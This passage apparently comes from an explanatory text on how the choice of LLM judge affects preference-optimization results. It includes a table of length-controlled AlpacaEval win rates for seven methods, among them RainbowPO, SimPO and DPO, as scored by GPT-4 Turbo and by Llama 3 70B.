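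Clear differences often remain when the judge changes. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed well with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on the winner (chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 and 0.71). Shared biases could explain some of that agreement.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) offer a more direct test in *Rainbow PO*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with seven methods, including their own RainbowPO, and had two judges score the results on AlpacaEval. The table gives length-controlled win rates after one pass through the training data.

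| Method | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPO | 48.1% | 61.4% |
| SimPO | 48.0% | 61.9% |
| DPO | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| KTO | 35.6% | 55.9% |
| IPO | 34.8% | 52.7% |
| CPO | 31.9% | 53.3% |
| ORPO | 22.9% | 48.4% |

Three pairs of methods with adjacent ranks swapped places between the GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B rankings, but any two methods whose GPT-4 Turbo scores differed by more than 3 points kept their order. Llama 3 70B belongs to the same family as the trained models, but all seven started from the same model, so a family preference should have raised their scores by similar amounts.

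The size of a gain varied more between judges than the ranking of methods did. After three passes, RainbowPO led plain DPO by 9.8 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 6.2 with Llama. Zhao and colleagues had used AlpacaEval results to choose RainbowPO's settings, which may have favored the benchmark's usual judge. Small effects could change direction. Adding only one component of RainbowPO to DPO lowered the score by 1.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo but raised it by 2.9 with Llama.
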